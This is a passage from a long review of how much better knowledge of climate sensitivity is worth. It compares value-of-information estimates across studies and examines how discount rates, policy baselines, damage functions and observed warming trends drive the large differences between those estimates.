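How a modeller represents learning can change the carbon price more than the speed of learning does. *Structure, shocks, and speed* (Jensen and Traeger, 2025) reports that similar-looking approaches can give very different risk premiums, meaning the extra carbon price that uncertainty justifies. As the planner learns, the variance of the estimate falls, which lowers the premium. But learning also moves the best estimate up or down unpredictably, which Jensen and Traeger show raises the premium.

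The invented example from the start shows why both effects belong in the calculation. The imperfect study left 100 of the original variance of 400, and the other 300 became the variance of the revised estimates. The two parts always add up to the original variance. Seen from today, a future study therefore leaves the risk of severe damage unchanged and only moves some of the uncertainty from the period after the study to the study's result. A model in which the variance shrinks while the best estimate stays fixed would leave out the 300, and its planner would set the carbon price too low.

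### Choosing how much to spend on observation

In all these models the planner learns for free. Hwang and colleagues let the planner pay to learn faster by buying more thermometers on land, ships and buoys. They estimate that running the existing ones cost about $450 million in 2005. In their model, yearly random variation in the global temperature has a standard deviation of about 0.10°C. It combines natural variation, with a standard deviation of 0.08°C, and measurement error, with a standard deviation of 0.06°C. (The squares of these two add up to the square of the total.) Spending on instruments reduces only the measurement error, whose variance halves when total investment doubles.

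The planner spends about $340 billion in the first year, roughly 750 times the current amount, and very little after that. Hwang and colleagues assume that the planner stops spending once the variance of the measurement error falls below a chosen level. The $340 billion is the cost of reaching that level, not an estimate of what observation is worth. Different levels give very different sums. The last column below follows from their formula.

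| Measurement error at which spending stops | First-year spending | Total random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01°C | $34 billion | 0.0806°C |
| 0.003°C | $340 billion | 0.0801°C |
| 0.001°C | $3.4 trillion | 0.0800°C |

The first $34 billion of spending achieves nearly all the available improvement. The next $300 billion or so reduces the total variation by only about 0.0005°C.

The extra spending also speeds up learning only modestly, halving relative uncertainty about ECS in 45 years instead of 51. Even perfect thermometers would make each year's temperature only about 1.6 times as informative, because natural variation remains. If warming is steady, the signal grows every year, so information accumulates with roughly the cube of time, as in the trend-error formula for satellites. Making every year 1.6 times as informative therefore shortens the wait by about 14%, close to the 12% that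 Hwang and colleagues found.

The planner pays so much to save six years partly because of the range of ECS that Hwang and colleagues start from. It puts about 20% of the probability above 5°C and about 4% above 10°C, well above what the IPCC's very likely range allows. Ruling out such extreme values is worth a great deal in the model. When Hwang and colleagues made learning 100 times as expensive in one test, the planner still spent $4.5 trillion in the first year, though this time it stopped well short of the limit. With the IPCC's range, the planner would probably spend much less.

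The extreme values may also explain why learning lowers the carbon tax in this model but hardly affects it in Jensen and Traeger's. Hwang and colleagues find that the tax is highest when the planner never learns, lower when the planner learns from existing thermometers, and lowest when the planner buys more thermometers. A small chance of an enormous ECS raises the tax, and a few decades of temperatures are enough to rule out most of that chance. Jensen and Traeger's bell curve gives extreme values very little weight, so there is less for learning to rule out.

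In the main runs, however, the true ECS is 3°C, so the planner is right to rule out high values. Ruling out low values and settling on a high one takes longer.

### How fast observations can settle climate sensitivity

Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, tested how quickly scientists could learn ECS and TCR from future temperatures and ocean heat. They used a simple climate model with an upper layer and a deep ocean to generate artificial observations for a chosen ECS, then tried to recover that ECS from the data. They treated every parameter of the model as uncertain, including how much heat the deep ocean can hold, whereas most earlier studies had treated only a few quantities as unknown. The number of unknowns matters because, according to Jensen and Traeger, adding just one more in a 2007 study by Leach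 could bring learning almost to a halt.

When the true ECS is 3°C, observations from 2020 to 2050 shrink the 90% range for ECS by 42% and the range for TCR by 65%. The results for ECS depend heavily on its true value:

| By 2100 | Low true ECS | True ECS of about 5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the 90% range for ECS | 1.16°C | 2.9°C |
| Error in the best estimate | 7% | 16% |

If ECS is about 5°C, the range after 80 more years of observations is still about as wide as the IPCC's very likely range today, and in 2050 it can be slightly wider than at the start. The range for TCR, by contrast, shrinks to between 33% and 44% of its original width by 2050, whatever the true value, and by 2100 the best estimate is within 1.5% of the truth.

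The deep ocean causes the difference, because it takes about 200 years to respond to extra carbon dioxide, while the air and upper ocean take about 10. Nearly everything scientists can observe this century comes from the fast response, which largely determines TCR. The slow response accounts for about 42% of the eventual warming when ECS is low and 56% when it is high, so scientists will have seen a smaller share of the warming if ECS is high.

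The formulas that Bauer and colleagues use make the asymmetry clear. If F is the energy added by doubling carbon dioxide, λ the extra energy the planet sheds per degree of warming, and γ the rate at which heat passes into the deep ocean, then approximately

ECS = F/λ and TCR = F/(λ + γ).

The IPCC's best estimates put F at 3.93 and λ at 1.31, and imply a γ of about 0.87. If scientists knew F and γ exactly and had measured TCR to within 0.1°C, they could place a true ECS of 2°C between 1.8 and 2.2°C, but a true ECS of 5°C only between 4.6 and 5.5°C, a range about twice as wide. Uncertainty about F and γ widens both ranges.

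Real learning will probably be slower than these results suggest. Bauer and colleagues analysed the artificial data with the same model that produced them and held the feedbacks constant. In the real climate, feedbacks change with the pattern of warming, which makes ECS harder to infer.

Mori and Shiogama assume that the range of ECS narrows equally fast whatever its true value. The results of Bauer and colleagues support a similar pace for the range of projected warming this century, which narrows by about two thirds by 2050 when ECS is 3°C, but not for the range of ECS itself. For a 2°C limit, the error may not matter much, because keeping to the limit this century depends mostly on the climate's fast response. It would matter more in a model where the worst damage comes after 2100.

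Waiting for observations is therefore more useful if ECS is low than if it is high. If ECS is low, a government that waits will probably find out by the middle of the century and can then relax its policy. If ECS is high, it may still be unable to tell 4°C from 5°C in 2100, after decades of emissions it cannot undo. In models with a strict limit, most of the gain comes from relaxing policy when ECS is low, so waiting provides much of that gain. The highest values of ECS account for much more of the gain in Hwang's model and the NASA calculation. For a planner worried about those values, research that does not depend on the deep ocean warming, such as work on clouds or past climates, is worth more than the average pace of learning would suggest.

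*Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity* (Romero-Wilcock and Wieners, 2026) uses an agent-based model, which simulates many separate decision-makers instead of one ideal planner. It tests five policy mixes, varying whether policymakers respond to new estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) and whether they plan for the expected value or for the worst 1% of cases. Choosing suitable policy instruments was vital for limiting both the warming and the economic side effects. A government with poor instruments may therefore gain little from knowing ECS better.

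Ordinary observations should narrow the TCR range considerably by 2050, so a research programme that roughly halved it in time for 2030 would probably add less than the $9.7 trillion Hope estimates for that reduction. If observations will halve the range by 2050 anyway, the programme would bring the knowledge forward by 20 years. At Hope's rate of about $60 billion for each year of delay, that is worth about $1.2 trillion, or an eighth of the $9.7 trillion. The true figure could be higher, because the cost of each year's delay probably rises as the wait gets longer.

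## Whether new knowledge of climate sensitivity has changed policy

Every dollar estimate so far assumes that somebody acts on the new knowledge. Hope's $10.3 trillion depends on governments re-optimising their emissions once they know more. In 2021 the IPCC halved the width of its likely range for ECS, and by 2026 the measured rate of warming was above the level at which Cooke and colleagues assumed the world would change policy. How governments responded to these two developments is some evidence of how much of the estimated value is realised in practice.

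### The IPCC's narrower range

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report put the likely range for ECS at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013, and its Sixth put it at 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. Sherwood (2024) judges the newer probabilities still approximately valid, so this seems to have been a real advance. The range narrowed by about the same proportion as in the TCR narrowing that Hope valued in trillions of dollars. But it is not obvious whether a government responding to the new range should have strengthened or weakened its climate policy, because the average hardly changed while both extremes became less likely.

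Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty*, offer a way to work out the direction. They ask what share of its consumption a society would give up to prevent all future climate damage. Suppose that warming of T degrees leaves a fraction e^(−βT²) of consumption, where β measures how harmful warming is, and that welfare is the logarithm of consumption. The loss of welfare is then βT², and its average is β times

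E[T²] = (mean of T)² + variance of T.

If T stands for ECS, willingness to pay rises when the average estimate rises, and also when the range widens.

Freeman, Groom and colleagues apply this rule to the two IPCC reports in *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (2026). The table uses the probability distributions from their working paper, *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness to act* (2025).

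| Whose beliefs about ECS | Mean | E[T²] | Chance of more than 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, Fifth report | 3.2°C | 14.2 | 8.4% |
| IPCC, Sixth report | 3.3°C | 11.5 | 0.4% |
| Sceptical policymaker, before reading either | 2.0°C | 8.0 | 4.1% |
| The same policymaker after the Fifth report | 2.46°C | 7.6 | 1.7% |
| The same policymaker after the Sixth report instead | 3.09°C | 10.1 | 0.1% |

For a policymaker who adopts the IPCC's probabilities, E[T²] falls by 19% between the Fifth and Sixth reports, and willingness to act falls with it. But real policymakers already have opinions when they read the reports. Freeman and colleagues imagine a sceptic who expects an ECS of 2°C and sees a one-in-three chance that it is below 1°C. The sceptic combines this opinion with the IPCC's by Bayes' rule, which weights each by its precision (one divided by the variance of the logarithm of ECS). The IPCC's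 estimate gets 68% of the weight with the Fifth report's wide range and 92% with the Sixth report's narrow one.

Reading the Fifth report raises the sceptic's average estimate of warming but more than halves the chance the sceptic gives to extreme warming. The second effect slightly outweighs the first, so the sceptic is a little less willing to act despite expecting more warming. Freeman and colleagues suggest that this could explain why, in some experiments, people who saw the scientific consensus became more convinced of climate change but no more willing to pay to prevent it.

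The Sixth report moves the average much further, and E[T²] rises by 26%. In the invented example at the start, where the best emissions cut is proportional to the average damage, the sceptic would cut about a quarter more.

The direction of the change depends only on the IPCC's median. This sceptic becomes more willing to act if the median is above 2.83°C. The median was 2.71°C in the Fifth report's distribution and 3.21°C in the Sixth's. The width of the range determines only how far the sceptic moves. But the sceptic's starting opinion is an assumption, and a policymaker who began with much greater fears would move the other way.

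In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its likely range for ECS from 2 to 1.5°C. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser argue that this may have been bad news, because the wider range meant that scientists understood the climate less well than they had thought. In one of their examples, low values of ECS become more probable while the most likely value rises from 3 to 3.25°C. The mean falls from 3.12 to 3.08°C, but the expected square of warming, E[T²], rises from 10.88 to 11.00, so society should pay slightly more to avoid warming.

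That increase is only about 1%, and it depends on the higher middle value. If the middle value had stayed at 3°C, E[T²] would fall to 10.1, and lowering the bottom of the range would be good news. The IPCC withdrew its best estimate of 3°C in the same revision, so its report gives no basis for choosing between the two middle values.

In theory, a government that responds to new knowledge could move policy in either direction, so these revisions are a weak test of whether governments respond. Emissions do not show a clear response either. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that greenhouse gas emissions averaged a record 54.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year for 2015 to 2024, but reports evidence that growth in carbon dioxide emissions is slowing. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been if the IPCC had kept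 its wider range.

### Warming has passed the satellite studies' trigger

The rate of warming allows a clearer test of whether new knowledge changes policy, because Cooke and colleagues stated in advance what finding would trigger a response and what the world would then do. The trigger is 95% confidence that warming exceeds 0.2°C per decade, which requires a measured rate at least 1.65 standard errors above that threshold.

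Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity warmed the planet by 0.27°C per decade between 2016 and 2025 (range 0.2 to 0.4°C). The observed trend was 0.30°C per decade. The low end of the range reflects the 5th percentiles of three methods for separating human from natural influences, so by this assessment warming has only just reached the trigger at roughly the required confidence.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, find a clearer margin. They subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun from five widely used temperature records. They then fitted two curves to the data since 1970, one in which warming speeds up steadily and one in which it changes pace once. The table gives the latest warming rate from each curve, with its standard error, in °C per decade.

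| Temperature record | Steady acceleration | Standard errors above 0.2°C | One change of pace | Standard errors above 0.2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 2.3 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 5.3 |
| NOAA | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 2.3 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 5.3 |
| HadCRU | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 1.7 | 0.34 ± 0.04 | 3.5 |
| Berkeley Earth | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 1.7 | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 4.0 |
| ERA5 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 2.3 | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 4.4 |

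All ten rates meet the condition, two of them barely. Foster and Rahmstorf consider the estimate that assumes a single change of pace, in 2013 or 2014, the better guide to the current rate. Its standard errors may be too small, because the date of the change was estimated from the same data. The correction for El Niño is also imperfect. RealClimate (2026), a website run by climate scientists, reports only "some evidence for acceleration". The average rate since the 1970s is about 0.2°C per decade, so without some acceleration the world would be at the trigger rather than past it. Still, the world has probably met the condition.

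The temperature trigger was met without CLARREO. Thermometers on land, ships and buoys supplied much of the evidence, and attribution studies separated out the human share. Those surface records go back to the 19th century. Cooke and colleagues started CLARREO's record in 2020, so in their model it could not have met the trigger before 2035, even at an ECS of 10°C. A satellite system launched now cannot make the trigger happen sooner, because it has already happened, so the $9.0 trillion estimate for the temperature trigger no longer applies to such a system. This does not affect the estimate for the cloud trigger.

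The early date is poor evidence of a high ECS. Forster and colleagues attribute most of the acceleration since the 2000s to falling aerosol pollution, which had been hiding part of the warming. Cooke and colleagues expected the uncertainty about aerosols to be much smaller by 2020, but it remains large. Together, aerosols and other human influences besides long-lived greenhouse gases may have changed the temperature in 2025 by anything from −0.8 to +0.2°C.

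The assumed switch to a lower emissions path has not followed. The world emitted about 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2025, including from land use. For that year, the business-as-usual path in the satellite studies has 12.4 billion tonnes, the DICE optimal path 10.0 billion and the Stern path 5.0 billion. Actual emissions are a little below business as usual but have not dropped suddenly towards the lower paths. It is too early to rule out a slower response, although the previous year's assessment already included the estimate of 0.27°C per decade.

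According to *Exactly how sensitive is our climate?* (2007), Myles Allen and Dave Frame of Oxford University warned against fixing carbon dioxide targets too early and thought an upper limit on ECS much less relevant to policy than people usually assume. Friederike Otto, Frame and colleagues later proposed, in *Embracing uncertainty in climate change policy*, that countries explicitly link their emissions goals to the climate's response as it emerges. Faster warming would then tighten the goals without a new political decision each time.

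### The United States stops pricing carbon damage

American policy has moved in the opposite direction from what the satellite studies assumed. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its emissions standards for vehicles, along with the 2009 finding that these emissions endanger public health. President Trump said this would save $1.3 trillion. The administration's own analyses put the costs at from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026). In September the agency also rescinded limits on power plants (Law360, *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*). Court challenges to both decisions were pending in November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

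A 2025 executive order also withdrew the guidance on the social cost of carbon on which Cooke and colleagues based their valuations, and disbanded the working group that wrote it. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, then told agencies that they would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, adds that even agencies legally required to quantify emissions should not convert the result into dollars.

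Clark argues against calculating at all because the uncertainties are too great, whereas in the value-of-information models, large uncertainty makes research worth paying for. A better measurement of ECS would probably not change Clark's position, because only one of the eight uncertainties on the list concerns how much emissions change the climate. Most of the others are economic, including future growth, technology and the choice of discount rate.

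Earlier changes in the official figure also had little to do with new knowledge of the climate. The Obama administration used $42 per tonne, and the first Trump administration less than $5, according to the journalist Lisa Friedman. The Biden administration used $190, as Chemnick (2025) reports in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. The figure therefore fell by a factor of more than 8, then rose by a factor of more than 38. In Hope's model, lowering TCR from 1.8 to 1.4°C changes the social cost of carbon by only a fifth.

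Since the withdrawal, the government whose rules the satellite calculations followed no longer uses those rules. That doesn't make the calculations wrong, because another government could use the same method.

### Simulated governments that do or do not update

Romero-Wilcock and Wieners compare governments that respond to new estimates of ECS with governments that ignore them, a comparison that history does not allow. Responding made very little difference unless the true ECS was very high, and mattered much less than the choice of policy instruments. They also expect responsiveness to matter less the longer climate policy remains inadequate.

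These results come from a single model and depend on the choice of five policy mixes. They still cast doubt on the most optimistic reading of Peck and Teisberg, who found that early information could be worth up to a thousand times more if it replaced a poor policy with a good one. In Romero-Wilcock and Wieners's simulation, better estimates of ECS do not make up for poor policy instruments. The exception for a very high ECS agrees with the NASA studies, where steep early cuts also have their greatest advantage when ECS is very high. A government could therefore have good reason to keep watching for a very high ECS while giving little attention to small revisions near 3°C.

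Small revisions may also leave the right decision unchanged, as Hope argued about British policy in 2013. Otto, Allen and colleagues had started that argument with their lower estimate of TCR, but they agreed with Hope. They told Carbon Brief that existing policies would be too weak even if their estimate was right.

### What the estimates measure

An economist can reply that none of this refutes the dollar figures, because they measure what knowledge could be worth to a decision-maker who responds to it and do not forecast what governments would do. Cooke and colleagues write that "better information is only valuable if we use it in an intelligent way."

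The reply is correct, but it limits what the figures can justify. To calculate the expected return on an observing system, a funder has to multiply its potential value by the chance that governments will act on the information and would not have acted without it. With the 2016 return of $36 to $45 per dollar at a 3% discount rate, the system would have paid for itself if that chance was above about 2 to 3%. At a 5% discount rate, the threshold would have been about 14%. The record since 2013 gives no reason to assume that the chance is near 100%, but it is too short to rule out 3%.

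### Adaptation without an agreement on emissions

Knowledge about the climate can also be useful where emissions policy ignores it. Freeman, Groom and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Better Predictions, Better Allocations*, model a decision-maker too small to affect the climate, such as a town, a firm or a household. It faces either severe or moderate damage, and before acting it receives a signal that changes its estimate of the odds. It can then save more to cover future losses, or invest in physical protection such as flood defences.

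A risk-averse decision-maker benefits from better information. It reduces the need to save as a precaution, and it is worth even more when physical protection is available, because the decision-maker can match the protection to the danger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town faces a 30% chance of severe flooding, which would cause $80 million in damage. A $30 million sea wall would prevent all of it. Without more information, the town should not build the wall, because the expected damage is only $24 million. If the town first learns whether the flooding will be severe, it builds only when the wall is needed, and its expected cost falls to $9 million. The information is therefore worth $15 million to the town, whatever other governments do about emissions.

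Such gains are easier to collect than those from changing the world's emissions, because the town that pays for the wall also gets the benefit. But they cannot substitute for Hope's $10.3 trillion, which comes from re-optimising emissions. ECS is also only a rough guide to local danger. Freeman, Groom and Zeckhauser cite three climate models with about the same average warming for China, but with projections that range from a wetter country to a much drier one. A Chinese official planning reservoirs would learn more from research showing which of these to expect than from a narrower range for ECS.

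## Which assumptions drive the numbers

The largest estimate in the table below is more than 500,000 times the smallest. The estimates differ mainly because economists discounted the future at different rates, assumed different policies would be followed if climate sensitivity were not known sooner, and assigned different dollar costs to warming and to preventing it. Disagreement about the climate explains very little of the gap.

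"Best hedge" means the best policy a planner can choose without the news. A year in brackets after an amount is its price year.

| Study | What the planner learns | How much, and when | Discount rate | Policy without the news | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Popp | All uncertain parameters | Exactly, one year sooner | Ramsey's rule | Best hedge | $1–2 billion |
| Harding and colleagues | ECS | Exactly, in 2020 instead of never | 3% | Best hedge | $18 trillion |
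| Hope | TCR | Range halved in time for 2020 | Ramsey's rule | Best hedge | $10.3 trillion (2005) |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2013, damages only | Whether warming exceeds 0.2°C per decade | 95% confidence, sooner than with existing satellites | 2.5%, 3%, 5% | Business as usual | $17.6, $11.7, $3.1 trillion (2008) |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2016 article, net of abatement costs | The same | The same | 2.5%, 3%, 5% | Business as usual | $16.7, $9.0, $1.07 trillion (2008) |
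| Cooke and colleagues, cloud study, net of abatement costs | The trend in sunlight reflected by clouds | The same | 2.5%, 3%, 5% | Business as usual | $38.8, $19.9, $2.0 trillion (2008) |
| Neubersch and colleagues | ECS | Exactly, in 2015 instead of 2075 | About 5.4% | Cuts that give a 66% chance of staying below 2°C | $355 billion a year (2012) |
| Mori and Shiogama | ECS | In steps up to 2050, or exactly from the start | None | Cuts strict enough for a 2°C limit | $298 or $528 trillion (2005) |

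Nordhaus and Popp estimate the value of learning one year sooner, while Neubersch and colleagues estimate a gain that recurs every year. The other results are totals, and Mori and Shiogama's covers a century of output without discounting.

### The cost of a year's delay

The cost of learning one year later is a better way to compare the estimates. Nordhaus and Popp put it at $1 to 2 billion. Hope's values for 2020 and 2030 differ by $0.6 trillion, or $60 billion per year of delay. The 2013 satellite study implies $250 billion a year, and the cloud study implies about $580 billion a year over the first five years.

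These figures are still not directly comparable. Hope's estimate is at least 30 times Nordhaus and Popp's, even though theirs covers everything uncertain in their model, including the two economic questions that make up three quarters of the value. Inflation explains less than a factor of two of the difference. The satellite figures measure the cost of delaying a launch, which delays the knowledge by less time because existing satellites keep observing in the meantime.

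The share of the value that a delay removes is easier to compare.

| Case | Value without delay | Share lost after ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | $10.3 trillion | 6% |
| Satellites, 2013 study, at 3% | $11.7 trillion | 22% |
| Satellites, cloud study, at 3% | $19.9 trillion | 29% |
| Any fixed sum postponed ten years, at 3% | – | 26% |

In the satellite estimates, a late launch costs about as much as postponing the entire benefit. This makes sense if the world does nothing until the trigger, because almost all of the benefit then has to wait for the instrument. Hope's planner, by contrast, already follows a reasonable path, and most of the decisions that knowing the sensitivity would improve come later in the century. The urgency in the satellite figures therefore probably comes more from the assumption of business as usual than from the climate.

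The discount rate affects the cost of delay less than it affects the total, at least when the calculation counts only damages. In the 2013 study, a ten-year launch delay loses $2.8 trillion at a rate of 2.5%, $2.5 trillion at 3% and $1.3 trillion at 5%. A higher rate reduces the total, but each year of delay then removes a larger share of it. The cost of delay depends more on the rate in the cloud study, which subtracts abatement costs. In that study, the first five years of delay cost about $1 trillion a year at 2.5% and $76 billion a year at 5%.

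### Discounting

Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% multiplies the satellite values by 5.6 for damages alone, by 15.6 after subtracting abatement costs, and by 19.5 for the cloud trigger. Wielicki estimates that the value changes by only about 30% when society decides differently, for example by requiring more confidence or choosing a different emissions path.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Revisiting the social cost of carbon*, explains why a difference of 2.5 percentage points in the discount rate matters so much. Damages grow with the economy, so their present value depends on the gap between the discount rate, r, and the growth rate, g. A yearly loss that starts at $1 and grows at rate g has a present value of about $1/(r − g). If growth is 2% a year, that comes to $33 at a discount rate of 5% and $200 at 2.5%, six times as much, because the gap shrinks from 3 points to half a point. Nordhaus's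 own estimates of the social cost of carbon for 2015 rise by a similar factor, from $19.70 per tonne at 5% to $128.50 at 2.5%.

Subtracting abatement costs makes the result more sensitive because the world pays for emissions cuts long before they avert damage. In an invented example, switching sooner costs $1 trillion 20 years from now and averts $5 trillion of damage 50 years from now.

| Present value, in trillions | At 2.5% | At 5% | Ratio |
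|---|---|---|---|
| Damage averted | $1.45 | $0.44 | 3.3 |
| Abatement cost | $0.61 | $0.38 | 1.6 |
| Net benefit | $0.84 | $0.06 | 14 |

The higher discount rate removes more than two thirds of the benefit but little more than a third of the cost, which leaves almost no net benefit. The 2016 article shows the same effect. On the path that limits warming to 2.5°C, a dollar of abatement averts $2.30 of damage at a discount rate of 2.5% but only $1.06 at 5%, so the net gain per dollar falls from $1.30 to 6 cents. On the Stern path, a dollar averts $1.60 of damage at the lower rate but only 58 cents at the higher one, where the cuts cost more than the damage they avert. The cloud trigger is probably the most sensitive to the discount rate because it usually comes later than the temperature trigger, which moves the benefits further into the future.

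The discount rate may matter even more for a planner who hedges. The loss from setting the wrong carbon price grows with the square of the error. If the error rises in proportion to the price, a price 6.5 times as high makes the loss in any one year about 42 times as large, provided the planner can still adjust the cuts freely. This figure comes only from the simple formula, and none of the hedging studies in the table reports such a comparison.

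Nordhaus argues for a high discount rate because he thinks it should match what people actually earn on investments, an average of about 4.25% a year up to 2100. If a dollar would grow at that rate elsewhere, spending it on emission cuts that return less leaves later generations poorer than they could have been. This argument holds only if someone makes the other investment and passes the proceeds on. Nordhaus also objects that a model with a much lower rate predicts that people save far more than they do.

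Stern argues for a low discount rate on ethical grounds. In his view, how much weight to give people not yet born is a moral choice that the returns living investors accept do not settle. Using Stern's discounting in Nordhaus's model raises the social cost of carbon for 2015 from $31 to $197 per tonne.

Part of the disagreement is about economic growth rather than ethics. Nordhaus's preferences give a discount rate of 1.5% + 1.45 × g, where g is annual economic growth per person. Nordhaus projects growth of 1.9%, which gives a rate of about 4.25%. Smith and colleagues kept the same preferences but projected slower growth, equivalent to 1.1% a year, which gives a rate of about 3.1%. A forecast of slower growth can therefore raise the estimated value of climate information even when the ethical assumptions stay the same.

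Analysts have moved towards discount rates lower than the US working group's 2.5%, 3% and 5%. A 2022 evaluation intended for American policymakers used 2% as its preferred rate. Cai cites a survey of experts with a median of 2%, a mean of 2.27% and a standard deviation of 1.62 points. Against that survey, the 5% results look more like a pessimistic test than a central case, and even the lowest rate in the satellite studies is above the median. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2.5% multiplies the net value of the temperature trigger by 1.86. If lowering it to 2% multiplied the value by the same factor again, the value would be about $31 trillion.

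### What governments would do without the news

In the invented example, the expected loss was $32 trillion with the best hedge and $30 trillion with knowledge of S. Now suppose that the government cuts no emissions until it learns S. Its expected loss without that knowledge is the average damage, $40 trillion, so learning S appears to be worth $10 trillion rather than $2 trillion.

But the government could have reduced its loss from $40 trillion to $32 trillion without any new information, by making the cut that suits the average. That $8 trillion is the value of acting, and only the remaining $2 trillion is the value of information.

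A trigger makes the contrast sharper, because the government then responds only to bad news. If S is 20, it still does nothing and loses 20. If S is 60, it cuts 60% and loses 42. Its expected loss is 31, which is 9 less than if it never acted but only 1 less than if it hedged without learning anything about S.

The satellite studies have this structure. In the main case of the cloud study, the new system never triggers if ECS is below about 3.2°C, which has a 57% chance under the study's probability distribution. The world then stays on business as usual for the whole century, and the satellites are worth nothing. At a 3% discount rate, switching to the 2.5°C path when the new system triggers gains an average of $50.9 trillion over business as usual, and switching when existing satellites trigger gains $42.6 trillion. With so much to gain from acting, a planner who knew only the odds would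 probably leave business as usual at once and use later measurements to adjust.

The studies do not estimate how much of the $9.0 trillion would remain if the world behaved in that way. But $8.3 trillion of it comes from making one fixed switch sooner, and only $0.7 trillion from choosing the path based on the trigger date. This split suggests that most of the $9.0 trillion is the value of acting sooner. The $0.7 trillion is not a proper estimate of the value of information, however, because the date of the fixed switch also depends on ECS.

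Cooke and colleagues defend their baseline as realistic. They argue that uncertainty about the climate is one of the main reasons politicians give for delaying a comprehensive policy, so better measurements would remove an obstacle. Wielicki likewise describes uncertainty about climate sensitivity as "holding back" better decisions. If they are right, the information causes the action, and the whole $10 trillion in the example counts as the information's value.

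The defence is only partly convincing. Governments have not followed the best hedge, but the temperature trigger has probably now been reached without governments making the switch that the studies assumed. This suggests that lack of proof was not the main obstacle. If a government that does nothing has only a one in five chance of acting on the news, the $10 trillion value falls to $2 trillion, the same as for a government that follows the best hedge.

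Emissions are also no longer quite on the business-as-usual path used in the satellite studies. In 2025 they were about 30% of the way from that path to the DICE optimal path. In the example, a government that makes 30% of the best hedging cut has an expected loss of about $36 trillion, so the news appears to be worth about $6 trillion instead of $10 trillion. The first cuts are cheap and avoid a lot of damage, so even a modest climate policy removes much of the value that a study with a business-as-usual baseline attributes to information.

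### Damages and the cost of cutting emissions

More harmful warming does not always make information more valuable. The next table multiplies both values of S in the example and keeps the cost of cuts the same. The government cannot cut more than 100% of emissions. Amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| Damages | Loss if nobody acts | Loss with the best hedge | Loss with knowledge | Value of information | Apparent value if nobody acts without the news |
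|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before: S = 20 or 60 | 40 | 32 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Doubled: 40 or 120 | 80 | 48 | 41 | 7 | 39 |
| Tripled: 60 or 180 | 120 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 74 |
| Five times: 100 or 300 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

The value of learning S at first grows roughly with the square of the damages. It peaks at just over $7 trillion when damages are a little more than twice the original level. Beyond that, a planner who doesn't know S already cuts all emissions, so learning S helps only if it turns out to be low enough to justify smaller cuts. At five times the original damages, cutting all emissions is right even if S is low, so learning S can't change the decision.

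The values in the last column never fall. A study that compares early knowledge with doing nothing would report a value of $150 trillion in a case where the information is worth nothing to a planner who hedges. Rising damage estimates therefore widen the gap between the values reported by the two kinds of study.

Damage estimates have risen substantially. In DICE, 3°C of warming costs 2.1% of world income and 6°C costs 8.5%. *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (Bjordal, Storelvmo and Smith, 2021) compares a Nordhaus function with one that Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner estimated in 2017, whose coefficient is about 3.5 times as large. At nearly 6°C of warming, productivity falls by 26.5% with Howard and Sterner's function and by 9.3% with Nordhaus's. Martin Weitzman proposed a still steeper curve, in which 6°C of warming cuts output by half.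 There is little evidence for any of these figures at 6°C.

Accounting for abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, raises these estimates. According to Cai, including five such risks that can trigger one another increases the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold.

The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of damage function. The US working group ran three integrated assessment models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, with the same growth, emissions and distribution of ECS. At a discount rate of 3%, the social cost of carbon for 2020 was $40 per tonne in DICE, $74 in PAGE and $22 in FUND. If the value of information grows with the square of this cost, the same discovery would be worth about eleven times as much in PAGE as in FUND. The DICE estimate rose from $40 in the 2010 version to $50 in the 2013 version and $87 in the 2016 version, which by the same rule would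 make information nearly five times as valuable. *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity* follows the working group's method, but notes that a 2017 study by the National Academies of Sciences found many parts of it in need of improvement.

A temperature limit works like a very steep damage function, which helps explain the large results for 2°C. Nordhaus found that forbidding warming above 2.5°C raises the social cost of carbon for 2015 from $31 to $184 per tonne. If the limit applies to the average over 100 years instead of the peak, the figure is $107, more than 40% lower.

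Cheaper clean energy, like higher damages, can raise or lower the value of learning S. If the cost of cuts in the example halves, learning S is worth $3.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion, because the government can make better use of what it learns. If the cost falls to a third, the value drops to $1.3 trillion. If it falls to a fifth, the value is zero, because the government should then cut all emissions whatever S is.

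Wielicki says a sudden fourfold fall in the cost of renewable energy and batteries would lower the value of better observations. Wielicki also says these costs ordinarily fall 15 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. At 20%, a fourfold fall takes about six doublings. Wielicki expects the value to rise if the damage estimates count harms that the official figures leave out, including ocean acidification, the loss of species and conflict over resources. Counting them does raise the value when the alternative is business as usual, but it could raise or lower the value for a planner who hedges.

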